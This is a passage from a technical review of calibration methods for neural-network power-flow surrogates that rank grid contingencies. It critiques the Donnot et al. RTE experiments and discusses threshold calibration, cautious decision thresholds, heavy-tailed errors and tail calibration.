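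| Shared σ of 7.2 A | Line A | 6 | 159 | 83 |
| Each line's own σ | Line B | 159 | 6 | 6 |
| Each line's own σ, but half the true size | Line B | 159 | 6 | 0.0003 |

In the first two rows, the operator uses the whole budget on the wrong line. In the last row, the ranking is perfect but the estimate of the remaining risk is far too low, so an operator who keeps checking until that estimate is small enough would stop too early. The two faults can occur separately, and a good ranking doesn't show that the risk estimate is good. In their risk-assessment paper, Donnot and colleagues similarly found that the network ranked contingencies well but underestimated the risk of the most dangerous grid states.

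An estimate of the residual risk adds up the stated probabilities of the unchecked cases, weighted by how likely each contingency is. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) defines stated probabilities as calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. If the events matter to different degrees, this has to hold separately for each group of equally important events.

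On the grid, single and double losses would be two such groups. If the model predicts ten too few overloads among the unchecked single losses and ten too many among the double losses, the total count is right, but the estimated residual risk is too low by about 0.054 because each single loss has 186 times the weight of a double loss.

Good calibration over all cases doesn't guarantee good calibration over the unchecked ones, because the ranking selected those for their low scores. Höltgen proves that most large random samples have nearly the same average calibration error as the population they come from, but the unchecked cases are not a random sample.

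### Threshold calibration

Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, address this problem for decisions that depend on whether a quantity falls above or below a cutoff. They consider a decision maker who has a forecast for each case and wants to know in advance how much loss a decision rule will cause. The reliability gap is the absolute difference between the average loss predicted from the forecasts and the actual average loss.

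Let h[x](y) be the stated probability that the true value in case x is at most y. Average calibration, the goal of quantile recalibration, requires the stated quantiles to be right over all cases together. For every c between 0 and 1,

Pr(h[X](Y) ≤ c) = c

Threshold calibration requires the same within a subset of the cases:

Pr(h[X](Y) ≤ c | h[X](y₀) ≤ α) = c, for every cutoff y₀ and every α and c between 0 and 1

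If y₀ is a line's limit, the condition h[X](y₀) ≤ α selects the cases with an exceedance probability of at least 1 − α. With α = 0.95, these are the cases an operator would check under a 5% threshold. The quantiles must be right among those cases. They must also be right among all cases, since α = 1 includes every case, and it follows that they are right among the unchecked cases too.

Average calibration isn't enough, as the next example shows. Half of the cases are quiet, with Gaussian errors of σ = 1 and a limit 3 units above the prediction. The other half are erratic, with σ = 3 and a limit 6 units above the prediction. The model uses the observed distribution of all the errors together for every case, so it is perfectly calibrated on average.

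| | Quiet cases | Erratic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stated exceedance probability | 8.0% | 1.1% |
| True exceedance probability | 0.13% | 2.3% |

A rule of checking every case with a predicted overload probability above 5% selects the quiet cases. With 1,000 cases of each kind, the model predicts that this rule will miss 11 overloads, but it misses 23. The model also predicts 91 overloads in total when 24 occur, because average calibration applies to quantiles over all cases, not to the probability that each case exceeds its own limit.

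Sahoo and colleagues prove that a threshold-calibrated forecast has no reliability gap for any threshold decision, meaning that it correctly predicts the decision's average loss. This is because the average loss is a weighted sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, and the forecast predicts both correctly. The guarantee does not extend to individual cases.

Sahoo and colleagues present threshold calibration as exactly the condition needed. But when the decision and the loss use the same limit, a weaker condition is enough. For every stated exceedance probability, the cases given that probability must exceed the limit at that rate, so 3% of the cases with a stated probability of 3% must exceed it. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses "threshold calibration" for a weaker property and calls Sahoo and colleagues' version "strong threshold calibration".

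Checking such properties normally takes many diagrams, as *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) notes, because each cutoff needs its own comparison of stated and observed frequencies. A power line usually has only one limit that matters, so one diagram per line would be enough.

The algorithm of Sahoo and colleagues starts from any forecast and repeats four steps:

1. Find the cutoff y₀ and level α at which the forecast deviates most from threshold calibration.
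2. Split the calibration cases into those with h[x](y₀) ≤ α and the rest.
3. Recalibrate the quantiles in each part separately, using isotonic regression.
4. Stop if the largest remaining deviation is below a chosen tolerance ε, and otherwise return to step 1.

It needs at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds, because each round brings the forecast closer to the true distribution by a minimum amount. With a finite calibration set, the guarantee holds only for that set. In the example, one round is enough to split the quiet cases from the erratic ones and recalibrate each part to the correct 0.13% and 2.3%. This reverses their order, which no single increasing correction could do.

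Sahoo and colleagues tested the method on a network's predictions of the lengths of about 26,000 intensive-care stays, based on 17 measurements from the first 24 hours. The hospital admits a new patient for a planned procedure if it expects a current patient to leave soon. The researchers varied both the cutoff for "soon" and the relative weights of the two kinds of mistake. The table also includes distribution calibration, a stricter standard that requires correct quantiles among all cases with the same predicted distribution.

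| Correction | Reliability gap, Gaussian forecasts | Loss, Gaussian forecasts | Reliability gap, flexible forecasts | Loss, flexible forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.189 | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Average calibration | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.165 |
| Threshold calibration | 0.017 | 0.170 | 0.015 | 0.166 |
| Distribution calibration | 0.033 | 0.173 | 0.077 | 0.188 |

Threshold calibration gave the most accurate estimates of the loss but didn't lower the loss itself compared with average calibration. In theory, distribution calibration should also close the gap between estimated and actual loss, but it made the flexible forecasts worse, probably because few calibration cases had similar stated distributions.

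The resource-allocation task was to predict local wealth from 4,191 satellite images of six African countries and give aid to regions below a wealth cutoff. Threshold calibration again had the smallest reliability gap, without increasing the loss. On a protein dataset, average calibration widened the gap at some cutoffs.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution is threshold-calibrated, despite being uninformative. The guarantee also doesn't strictly apply to an operator with a fixed budget, because the threshold is then the score of the last case checked, which depends on how dangerous the other contingencies are at that moment.

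A forecast for the whole grid has 186 probabilities, and fully calibrating it requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) describes decision calibration, a more modest goal that requires the estimated loss to match the true loss only for a chosen class of loss functions and decision rules.

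*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is enough for a cautious decision maker, one who prepares for the worst case the calibration guarantee allows. With decision calibration, the best policy is to act as if the forecasts were correct. With a weaker guarantee, it is generally to act on a more pessimistic version of them. In tests on two datasets, a pessimistic rule did better when conditions changed in a way that preserved the guarantee, and only slightly worse when they didn't change.

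### A cautious threshold

If an operator can choose how many cases to check, miscalibration matters only when it puts a case on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Suppose a check costs 1 and a missed overload costs 20. Checking is then worthwhile when the true probability of an overload is above 1/20, or 5%. If contingencies with a stated probability of 3% actually cause overloads 4% of the time, skipping them is still right, so the error doesn't change the decision. If the actual figure is 8%, skipping costs an average of 1.6 per case, which is 0.6 more than checking.

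Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive a general expression for this loss. They also prove that moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating if the actual frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. In the example, if 5% of the cases with a stated probability of 2% caused overloads, the operator could check every case with a stated probability above 2%. Finding that threshold requires the same calibration data as correcting the probabilities.

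Sometimes an operator knows roughly how large the miscalibration could be but not its direction. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the extra loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight. Their examples are medical, but the argument applies here too. Let t be the correct threshold for calibrated probabilities, v the stated probability and α the largest possible difference between stated and actual frequency. The actual risk then lies between v − α (or zero, if v is less than α) and v + α.

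Apart from a constant factor, skipping the case costs at most v + α − t more than checking it. Checking it costs at most t − (v − α) more than skipping it, or t if v is less than α. If t is at least α, the two are equal at v = t, so the threshold stays where it is. If t is smaller than α, they are equal at v = 2t − α, which is lower than t. The reason is that a small risk can be underestimated by more than it can be overestimated, since it can't be less than zero. For t = 5%, the thresholds are:

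| Largest possible miscalibration α | Threshold for checking |
|---|---|
| up to 5 percentage points | 5% |
| 6 points | 4% |
| 8 points | 2% |
| 10 points or more | 0% (check everything) |

Rothblum and Yona derive a second formula for cases where only the average miscalibration is known. Knowing only the average is a weaker guarantee, so the threshold falls faster as miscalibration grows. For t = 5%, it reaches the bottom of the scale at an average miscalibration of about 5.3 points.

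They tested both formulas on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, of whom 23% died within six months. The cautious threshold helped when the model had few training cases, but with more, assuming a large α made decisions worse. The model was poorly calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, and at some thresholds using it was worse than treating everyone or no one. A cautious threshold with α = 0.2 essentially removed that harm. The formula based on the largest miscalibration often did worse than the ordinary threshold, because a few high-risk groups with little data determined α.

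If α is the same for every contingency, a lower threshold adds cases to the checklist without reordering it. It can change the priorities if α differs between groups. Suppose t is 5% and α is 2 points for single losses and 8 points for double losses, which the network may predict less accurately. The operator would then skip a single loss at 4% but check a double loss at 3%.

The method is less helpful when a missed overload is extremely expensive. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a check, t is 0.1%, and the formula means checking every case unless the probabilities are accurate to within 0.2 percentage points. An operator who can't check every case still has to rely on the ranking.

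## What did the power-grid experiments show?

Donnot, Guyon, Marot, Schoenauer and Panciatici published both of their 2018 contingency studies with RTE, the French transmission operator. In the ranking paper, they tested whether a neural network could rank the dangerous contingencies first. In the risk-assessment paper, they tested whether it could also estimate a grid state's total risk.

### The test grid and the network

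Both studies use a 118-node, 186-line grid from Matpower, a library for testing power-system algorithms. The researchers varied its production and consumption to imitate French data, for example by correlating demand across the grid and occasionally disconnecting generators. They chose the lines' thermal limits, aiming for about 1% of single-line losses to be dangerous, as French operators estimate for their own grid. With these limits, 1.75% of single-line losses and 4.22% of double-line losses were dangerous, or about 3 single and 726 double losses per grid state.

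| | Ranking paper | Risk-assessment paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 500 grid states with all single losses; for one of two networks, also 5,000 random double losses per state | 500 grid states with all single losses |
| Calibration set | 75 states, all single and double losses | 100 states, all single and double losses |
| Test set | 25 states, all single and double losses | 100 states, all single and double losses |
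| Contingencies in the test set | 434,775 | 1,739,100 |

The network takes production and consumption as inputs and returns the flow on every line. Donnot and colleagues encode which lines are out with a design they call guided dropout. Each line has a fixed pattern of ones and zeros. When that line is out of service, the network multiplies the outputs of one hidden layer by the pattern, which switches off some of the units. When two lines are out, it multiplies by both patterns, so a network trained only on single-line outages can still produce predictions for double outages.

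Donnot and colleagues had already tested the design on this grid. They trained the network on the intact grid and on single-line outages, then used it to predict flows after 200 randomly chosen two-line outages. Its squared error was lower than that of the DC approximation, the usual linear simplification of power-flow calculations. A more conventional network, with one extra input per line to mark outages, did worse than the DC approximation even on single-line outages.

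### Three simulations instead of 186

The ranking paper compares two neural networks with the operators' current practice of simulating all single losses first, then the double losses in random order.

| | Operators' order | Network trained on single losses | Network trained on single and double losses | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Residual risk after 186 simulations, as a share of the total | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
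| Simulations needed to match the operators' residual risk | 186 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last row has the most impressive result, which Donnot and colleagues describe as a speedup of more than 50 times. The speedup depends on dangerous single losses being rare. An operator who simulates all 186 losses finds about three dangerous ones, and the other 183 runs don't reduce the risk. Any method that ranks those three first needs only three runs. If the researchers had set the limits so that 10% of single losses were dangerous, even a perfect ranking would have needed about 19 runs.

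The saving also depends on the operator knowing when to stop. Donnot and colleagues knew the stopping point because they had simulated every contingency in the test states. In a control room, an operator who stops after three runs has to trust the network's low scores for the other 183 single losses.

With the full budget of 186 simulations, the gains are smaller. The better network lowered the residual risk from 0.59 to 0.46 of the total, a reduction of 22%, although according to the abstract the risk "decreases dramatically" with no extra computation. This reduction is close to the largest possible, because 186 simulations can cover only about a quarter of the dangerous double losses. The network trained only on single losses made a negligible difference, lowering the residual risk from 0.59 to 0.58.

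The Gini coefficient measures how quickly the residual risk falls as the operator works down the whole list of 17,391 contingencies, on a scale from 0 for a random order to 1 for a perfect one. The operators' score of 0.41 is the share of the total risk that comes from single losses, since these make up only 1% of the list.

Both networks also find the dangerous single losses almost immediately, so the rest of their Gini coefficients must come from how they order the double losses. The reported figures imply that, for double losses alone, the network trained on single losses would score about 0.2 and the other about 0.9, where 0 is again random and 1 is perfect.

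This weakens Donnot and colleagues' conclusion that the method is robust to differences between training and test conditions. They based that conclusion partly on the network trained on single losses, which also needed only three simulations. But those simulations were mostly of single losses, the kind of contingency it had trained on. On the unfamiliar double losses, it was only modestly better than a random order.

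The gap between the two networks may not come entirely from training on double losses. The better network also had about 28 times as many training examples, although both trained for the same number of steps.

### A logarithm in place of the probability ratio

Donnot and colleagues obtained these rankings with the logarithm of the probability ratio, after the ratio itself had ranked all the single losses first. Ranking by the ratio would have left a residual risk of 0.59 however good the network was, because the first 186 simulations would have covered the same cases as in the operators' order. Using the logarithm allowed the risk to fall to 0.46.

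With the logarithm, a single loss outranks every double loss once its stated overload probability reaches about 19%, rather than 0.54%. The paper's two ratios, 1,000 and 186, have logarithms of 6.9 and 5.2, so the discrepancy between them becomes almost irrelevant. Using 1,000 would lower the threshold only to about 14%.

If the scores were calibrated, the logarithm would make the ranking worse. A single loss with a true 10% chance of causing an overload carries as much risk as about 19 double losses combined that are certain to cause one, yet the logarithmic weighting ranks it below all 19. The weighting can improve the ranking only if many of the small probabilities predicted for single losses are false alarms. It did improve the ranking, which is indirect evidence that those probabilities were too high.

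Donnot and colleagues partly attribute this to non-Gaussian errors, but a pooled σ that is too large for single losses could also explain it. The paper doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The logarithm was the best of several weightings tested, but the paper doesn't say which data were used to choose it. If the choice was based on the 25 test states, the reported results are probably a little too good.

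### Estimating the total risk

In the risk-assessment paper, Donnot and colleagues trained the network only on single losses. For each of the 100 test states, they multiplied every contingency's score by its probability and added up the results. They then compared this estimate with the true total from the simulator.

The risk estimates were wrong by 8.7% on average, which is quite accurate given how the risk is distributed. Based on the shares of dangerous contingencies, a typical state has a total risk of about 0.039, and each dangerous single loss contributes 0.0054 of that, or 14%. Scoring one of these losses as harmless would therefore cause a larger error than the 8.7% average.

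The correlation between estimated and true risk was 0.96, so the network could distinguish risky grid states from safer ones. But correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, since it would still be 0.96 if every estimate were halved. In the states with the highest true risk, the estimates were too low, which Donnot and colleagues call misleading and unsuitable for operators.

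The researchers then ran the simulator on the 186 contingencies with the highest scores, used the true outcomes for those, and kept the network's estimates for the rest. The average error fell to 2.5%. Much of this improvement is expected, because simulating a contingency removes its error, and single losses, where one mistake changes the total most, tend to rank higher. A mistake about one double loss changes the total by less than 0.1%.

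A network trained on single losses estimated the total risk well in one paper but ranked the double losses poorly in the other. This may be because thousands of scores for double losses can add up to nearly the right total even if many of them are assigned to the wrong contingencies.

### What clipping does to the bias correction

In the risk-assessment paper, Donnot and colleagues subtract b from each score, where b is the average score minus the average true outcome over the calibration set. They then replace negative results with zero and call the resulting scores unbiased.

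The corrected scores have the right average on the calibration set until the last step, which clips them at zero and can undo most of the correction. In an invented example, 4 of 100 contingencies are dangerous, so unbiased scores should add up to 4. The original scores add up to 7, so b is (7 − 4)/100 = 0.03.

| Contingencies | Original score | After subtracting b | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
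| 4 dangerous | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 16 harmless | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 80 harmless | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Sum of all scores | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

The subtraction removes the excess of 3.0, but clipping restores 2.4 of it. Clipping restores more of the bias when more scores are near zero. On the test grid, about 96% of contingencies are harmless, so a large share of the scores could be near zero.

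The problem is easy to fix by choosing the subtracted number so that the average is right after clipping. In the example, subtracting 0.15 leaves 0.80 for each dangerous case and 0.05 for each of the 16 harmless ones, for a total of 4.0.

If b is negative, the original scores were too low, so the correction raises every score and clipping has no effect. The paper doesn't report b, so the size of the remaining bias is unknown.

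Even without clipping, the correction would not make the risk estimate unbiased, because b weights all contingencies equally and the total risk does not. Suppose that, on average, the scores are one percentage point too high for single losses and about 0.01 percentage points too low for the far more numerous double losses. Then b would be zero, but the estimated total risk would still be too high by about 0.01, a quarter of its typical value. Separate corrections for single and double losses would avoid this.

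A constant correction can also produce the errors that Donnot and colleagues saw in the riskiest states. For example, dangerous contingencies might score 0.9 on average instead of 1, and harmless ones just enough above zero to make the overall average right. If 4% of contingencies are dangerous overall, the estimate is then about 10% too high for a state where 2% are dangerous, and about 5% too low for a state where 8% are. Taking the maximum over the lines may add to the underestimate, since a heavily loaded grid probably has more lines close to their limits.

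Clipping has a useful side effect when b is positive. It sets the score of a harmless single loss to zero if that score is below b, which ranks it below every double loss that still has a positive score. This may be why the risk-assessment paper could rank contingencies by their actual probabilities, without the logarithm.

### The missing comparison

Donnot and colleagues introduced the per-line variances because they feared that overconfidence could lead to a bad ranking "with dramatic effects". Neither paper tests this, since all of the network rankings use the variances and none is compared with a ranking of the same predictions without them. The error model's contribution to the Gini coefficient of 0.95 could therefore be large, zero or negative.

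In the one comparison in the papers that keeps the error model the same, training on double losses as well as single ones raised the Gini coefficient from 0.52 to 0.95. The gain came from better predictions, and a coefficient of 0.95 leaves little room for a better error model to improve the ranking.

The researchers did not test sorting the same contingencies by the smallest raw margin on any line. This would have needed no extra simulations, because they already had the predictions, the limits and the true outcomes. Under the maximum rule, sorting this way gives the same order as using a single σ for all lines, before any weighting by event probability.

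Sorting by percentage loading, the predicted flow divided by the limit, would have been a harder test for the variances. If each line's σ is the same percentage of its limit, the standardised margin is

(cᵢ − ŷᵢ)/σᵢ = (1 − ŷᵢ/cᵢ)/k, where k = σᵢ/cᵢ

and sorting by loading gives exactly the same order as sorting by exceedance probability. Large lines plausibly have both larger limits and larger errors, so loading alone might capture much of the benefit of the variances without any calibration set. The variances can improve on it only where the error relative to the limit differs between lines or where the ranking has to weigh single losses against double ones.

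The papers also don't compare stated overload probabilities with observed frequencies, although the test sets contain hundreds of thousands of contingencies with known outcomes. Their closest check is the 8.7% error in total risk, but total risk is a weighted sum of the scores, so errors in individual scores could cancel out.

The operators' order is also an easy baseline to beat, because it uses no information about the current state of the grid beyond the number of lines lost. Comparing the neural network with a ranking based on the DC approximation would have shown whether the network was needed. The earlier test of guided dropout compared the two methods by squared error, which doesn't measure how well they rank contingencies.

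### Later work by the group

The group's later papers focus on making the predictions more accurate and more consistent with physics. In *LEAP nets for power grid perturbations* (2019), Donnot, Donon and colleagues replaced guided dropout with a design that represents a change in the grid as a shift in the network's internal features.

Donnot and colleagues tested the new design on the 118-node grid and on records from 2012 to July 2017 for 387 lines around Toulouse. They measured only the squared error, and wrote that accuracy had to improve before operators could use the system. Donon, Clément and Donnot (2019), in *Neural Networks for Power Flow*, trained a network to satisfy the physical laws directly instead of imitating a simulator, and reported its accuracy and computing time.

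*Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that RTE also helped to run, in 2024, on a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. Entrants trained their models on grids with at most one line disconnected, and the organisers tested the models on grids with one or two lines disconnected. Speed counted for 40% of the score, accuracy for about 40% and agreement with physical laws for about 20%. The organisers measured accuracy for currents by the average percentage error on the highest 10% of values. This measure focuses on heavily loaded lines, but it doesn't give the probability of an overload or test how well a model ranks contingencies.

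The winning entry used a neural network only for a first guess, then solved the power-flow equations iteratively. It was about 8 times as fast as the reference solver, and the second- and third-place entries were about 10 and 12 times as fast. In 2018, the group reported speedups of 300 to 2,000 times, but compared with RTE's production simulator, which is slower than the reference solver. A faster solver lets an operator check more contingencies directly and rely less on the ranking.

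Leyli-abadi, Marot and Picault (2025), in *Study Design and Demystification of Physics Informed Neural Networks for Power Flow*, used similar criteria on two smaller grids. They trained an ordinary network on cases with at most one line out. Its average error in voltage angle was 40 times as large with two lines out as with one on the 14-node grid, and twice as large on the 36-node grid. If errors in line flows grow similarly, one σ per line can't describe the errors in both cases. The study doesn't include an error model that would show this.

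Rahman and colleagues, who are outside the group, do not train on outages. They represent a lost line as a change in the power entering the grid at its two ends, and apply a network trained on the intact grid repeatedly until its output stops changing. On the 118-node grid, they certified that this process converges for every single loss they tested. The converged answer can still differ from the simulator's, so comparing it with a thermal limit still requires an estimate of the error.

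## What goes wrong when the errors are not Gaussian?

Even if σ is correct for every line, the exceedance probabilities can be wrong, because they also depend on the shape of the error distribution. Donnot and colleagues assume a Gaussian, which makes errors of several σ extremely rare. The errors of real surrogates often have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a Gaussian with the same σ.

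### Where the large errors come from

One likely cause is that some cases are harder to predict than others. As in the earlier example of quiet and erratic cases, pooling Gaussian errors with different variances produces heavier tails than a single Gaussian has. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, gives an exact result for variances that follow an inverse-gamma distribution, a common model for unknown variances. The pooled errors then follow Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails when its degrees of freedom ν are fewer. At ν = 2 or below, its variance is infinite.

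Pernot fitted this model to the errors in nine sets of machine-learning predictions in chemistry and materials science. The estimates of ν ranged from 0.8 to 10, and six of the nine were below 3. Dividing each error by the σ stated for that prediction raised the median ν from 2.7 to 4.9. A variance that depends on the input therefore made the tails lighter but did not make the errors Gaussian. In a later collection of 33 materials datasets, more than five in six had heavy-tailed errors.

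Errors can also be skewed, with large misses more common in one direction. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) describes a search for inputs that maximize the error of a graph neural network used as a power-flow surrogate. The search found larger errors for voltages predicted too high than for voltages predicted too low. The paper suggests that the network has difficulty when the true voltage is relatively low. A symmetric error model would then understate the risk of falling below a lower voltage limit, although a search for the worst cases doesn't show how often they occur.

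Some surrogates also fail badly on rare occasions. Okoyomon, Yaniv and Goebel (2025), in *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction*, tested four networks on the kinds of local distribution grids the networks had been trained on. The largest error at any node was roughly 9 to 30 times the average error on a typical grid. If all the errors came from one Gaussian, the average absolute error would be 0.8σ, so even a ratio of 9 would mean an error of more than 7σ, which has a probability of less than one in a trillion. *A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow* (2025) reports a similar failure in one part of a 69-node grid, which a further calculation step corrected.

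### The case for a Gaussian

The Gaussian error model requires estimating only the standard deviation for each output. With 75 independent Gaussian residuals, that estimate is accurate to about 8%, but 75 residuals provide almost no direct evidence about errors of 4σ.

The Gaussian can also be adequate for moderate risks when the tails are heavy. Take a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Its variance is 3, so we divide it by √3 to give it the same σ as a standard Gaussian. The probability of an error more than k standard deviations above zero is then

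1/2 − (1/π)[k/(1 + k²) + arctan k]

At k = 1.64, where the Gaussian gives 5%, this formula gives 3.3%. An operator who checks every case above 5% would run some unnecessary simulations but would not miss cases above the threshold.

A 95% Gaussian interval would contain 95.7% of these errors, so a coverage test at that level would hardly detect that they are not Gaussian. The 50% interval would contain 67%. *Beyond Car Sharing* (Lobato, Achir and Viana, 2026) reports a similar contrast in predictions of the computing capacity that vehicles could supply near 45 mobile-network base stations in Beijing. The network used a Gaussian error model with a correction tuned for 95% intervals. Those intervals contained 95.7% of the true values, but the average gap between stated and actual coverage at four levels from 50% to 95% was 13.2 percentage points. At some quantile levels, coverage was 17 points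 too low for the steadiest stations and 24 points too high for the most volatile ones.

### Remote risks

The next table compares three error distributions with the same overall σ: a Gaussian, a Student-t, and the distribution for a hypothetical surrogate that fails once in every 1,000 cases. The surrogate's errors are Gaussian both when it works and when it fails, but σ is 50 times as large when it fails.

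| Standardised margin k | Gaussian | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | One failure in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.69% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.31% | 0.04% |

The Gaussian and Student-t probabilities are equal at a margin of about 2.1. At smaller margins, the Gaussian overstates the risk by a factor of at most 1.8. At larger margins, it understates the risk, by a factor of 5 at a margin of 3 and about 100 at 4. Far from the centre, doubling the margin divides the Student-t probability by about 8, whereas going from 4 to 8 divides the Gaussian probability by about 50 billion.

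The rare failures raise the overall σ to almost twice the typical error in the other 999 cases. The Gaussian therefore overstates the risk by a factor of about 40 at a margin of 2, but still understates it by a factor of 14 at a margin of 4.

These differences matter for the residual risk because most contingencies are far from any limit. If 10,000 unchecked contingencies each have one line with a margin of 4, the Gaussian predicts 0.3 overloads among them, while the Student-t distribution predicts 31.

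Under the maximum rule, the ranking stays the same if all the lines have errors of the same shape, but it can change if the shapes differ. A line with Student-t errors and a margin of 4 has a 0.31% probability of an overload, more than twice the 0.13% for a line with Gaussian errors and a margin of 3. Sorting by margin would wrongly rank the first line as less likely to overload.

Donnot and colleagues suggest that non-Gaussian errors helped to push all the single losses to the top of their ranking. Whether this is plausible also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Rare failures could have this effect by inflating σ. Student-t errors probably would not, because the Gaussian probability would be too low at 2.55, the margin at which a single loss overtook a certain double-loss overload.

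### Heavy tails make σ harder to estimate

The formula for the standard error of σ̂² depends on the kurtosis, which is infinite for a Student-t distribution with 4 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 3 degrees of freedom, σ² is finite but its estimate has an infinite standard error. Most small samples contain too few of the rare large errors, so σ̂ is usually too small, though occasionally one enormous error makes it much too large.

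Bootstrapping, a common way to measure such uncertainty, recalculates an estimate on many random resamples of the data. Pernot tested 95% bootstrap intervals for the mean squared standardised error on simulated datasets of 5,000 cases. The intervals became unreliable when the standardised errors had fewer than about 6 degrees of freedom. With 2.1 degrees of freedom, they contained the correct value only 65% of the time. When the tails are this heavy, the spread between the 75 calibration states is a similarly unreliable measure of the uncertainty of σ̂.

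A simple check of the error distribution's shape is to divide the mean absolute residual by σ. This ratio is 0.80 for a Gaussian, 0.64 for the Student-t distribution in the table and 0.45 for the surrogate with rare failures. Pernot uses a related measure, the scaled difference between the mean and the median of the squared errors. This measure is about 0.64 for a Gaussian, and Pernot advises caution with variance-based checks when it exceeds 0.8.

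Neither measure shows the direction of the large errors, but counting the residuals above 2σ and below −2σ separately does. Counting at 3σ is less useful with a small sample. Among 75 independent residuals, the expected number above 3σ is 0.1 for the Gaussian and 0.5 for the Student-t distribution, so the most likely count is zero for both.

### Tail calibration

An operator can also test the exceedance probabilities directly. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) defines forecasts as tail calibrated when true values exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and the values above it are spread correctly over the predicted tail. The definition uses thresholds that approach the highest possible value, whereas the natural threshold for a power line is its fixed limit.

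The check for how often values exceed the limit is the occurrence ratio:

occurrence ratio = number of observed exceedances / sum of the forecast exceedance probabilities

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts understate the risk. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with simulated Gaussian data and a threshold one σ above the mean. The ratio was 1.34 for a forecast with σ 15% too small and 0.63 for one with σ 50% too large. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies the same ratio to forecasts of extreme heat.

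The condition on the values above the threshold matters if a large overload is worse than a small one. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster that predicts the right average number of exceedances at every threshold but severely underestimates how far values exceed a high threshold. An operator who only needs to know whether a line exceeds its limit can use the occurrence ratio alone.

The probabilities can be wrong even when the ratio is 1. Suppose the errors follow the Student-t distribution above, and a Gaussian model is applied to 1,000 cases with a margin of 1 and 22,000 with a margin of 4. The model predicts 159 exceedances, almost all among the cases with a margin of 1. About 159 occur, but 68 of them are among the cases with a margin of 4, where the model predicted fewer than one. Calculating the ratio separately for each range of predicted probabilities would reveal the problem.

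Measuring the ratio takes a lot of data. If exceedances are rare and independent, the ratio's relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of exceedances, so 100 exceedances give a relative standard error of about 10%.

### A flat histogram can be misleading

A more common test is to plot a histogram of the percentile at which each true value falls in its forecast distribution. A flat histogram is evidence only that the forecasts are calibrated on average. Individual forecasts can still be miscalibrated if their errors are opposite and cancel out.

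Allen and colleagues give an example in which the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster always spreads half of the probability evenly over that range and places the other half either between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2, depending on a coin toss. When the other half is below the range, the true values fall evenly over the upper 50 percentiles of the forecast, and when it is above, they fall evenly over the lower 50, so the combined histogram of percentiles is flat.

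If the limit is 0.9, the true value exceeds it 10% of the time, but the forecaster gives a probability of either 5% or 55%, averaging 30%. The occurrence ratio is therefore one third. With a limit of 0.99, the ratio is only about 0.04.

The histogram does not show this because it sorts cases by percentile. A fixed limit falls at a different percentile in each forecast, so the cases that exceed it are scattered across the histogram. Quantile recalibration flattens the histogram, but Wessel and Allen (2026) confirmed on benchmark datasets that it can leave forecasts of extreme values miscalibrated (*Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*).

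Average accuracy is also an unreliable guide to whether a forecast's tails are right. Allen and colleagues compared corrected rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, using more than 81,000 pairs of forecasts and observations. They measured accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the value that occurred. Forecasts based on a logistic distribution were about 1% more accurate than those based on a generalised extreme value distribution, but their tails were much too light, even though a logistic distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

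The extreme value forecasts were much better calibrated in the tail, though a statistical test still found errors in the predicted amounts above 5 and 10 millimetres. In another weather experiment (*TailWeather*, 2026), a correction reduced the typical error of seven-day wind speed forecasts by 30–55% but made the detection of extreme events worse for every hazard and forecast period tested.

### The UK wind-speed study

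Wessel and colleagues tested whether different training could improve predictions in the tail. They corrected three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 UK weather stations, training on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and testing on the following 15 months. About 2.5% of the training observations exceeded their threshold of 12.5 metres per second.

The researchers compared a linear model, a small neural network and a generative model. The first two each output a Gaussian cut off at zero, because wind speed can't be negative. The generative model produces 250 possible wind speeds for each forecast, and its predicted distribution has no fixed shape. The researchers trained the neural network and the generative model 100 times each to see how much the results depended on chance.

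With ordinary training on the CRPS, none of the three methods was reliably calibrated in the tail. The linear model was well calibrated overall, but its tail was too light. All 100 neural networks were well calibrated overall and had similar accuracy. They differed only in the randomness of their training, but some were reasonably calibrated above the threshold and others were badly wrong. All 100 generative models were miscalibrated in the tail, so removing the Gaussian assumption did not solve the problem.

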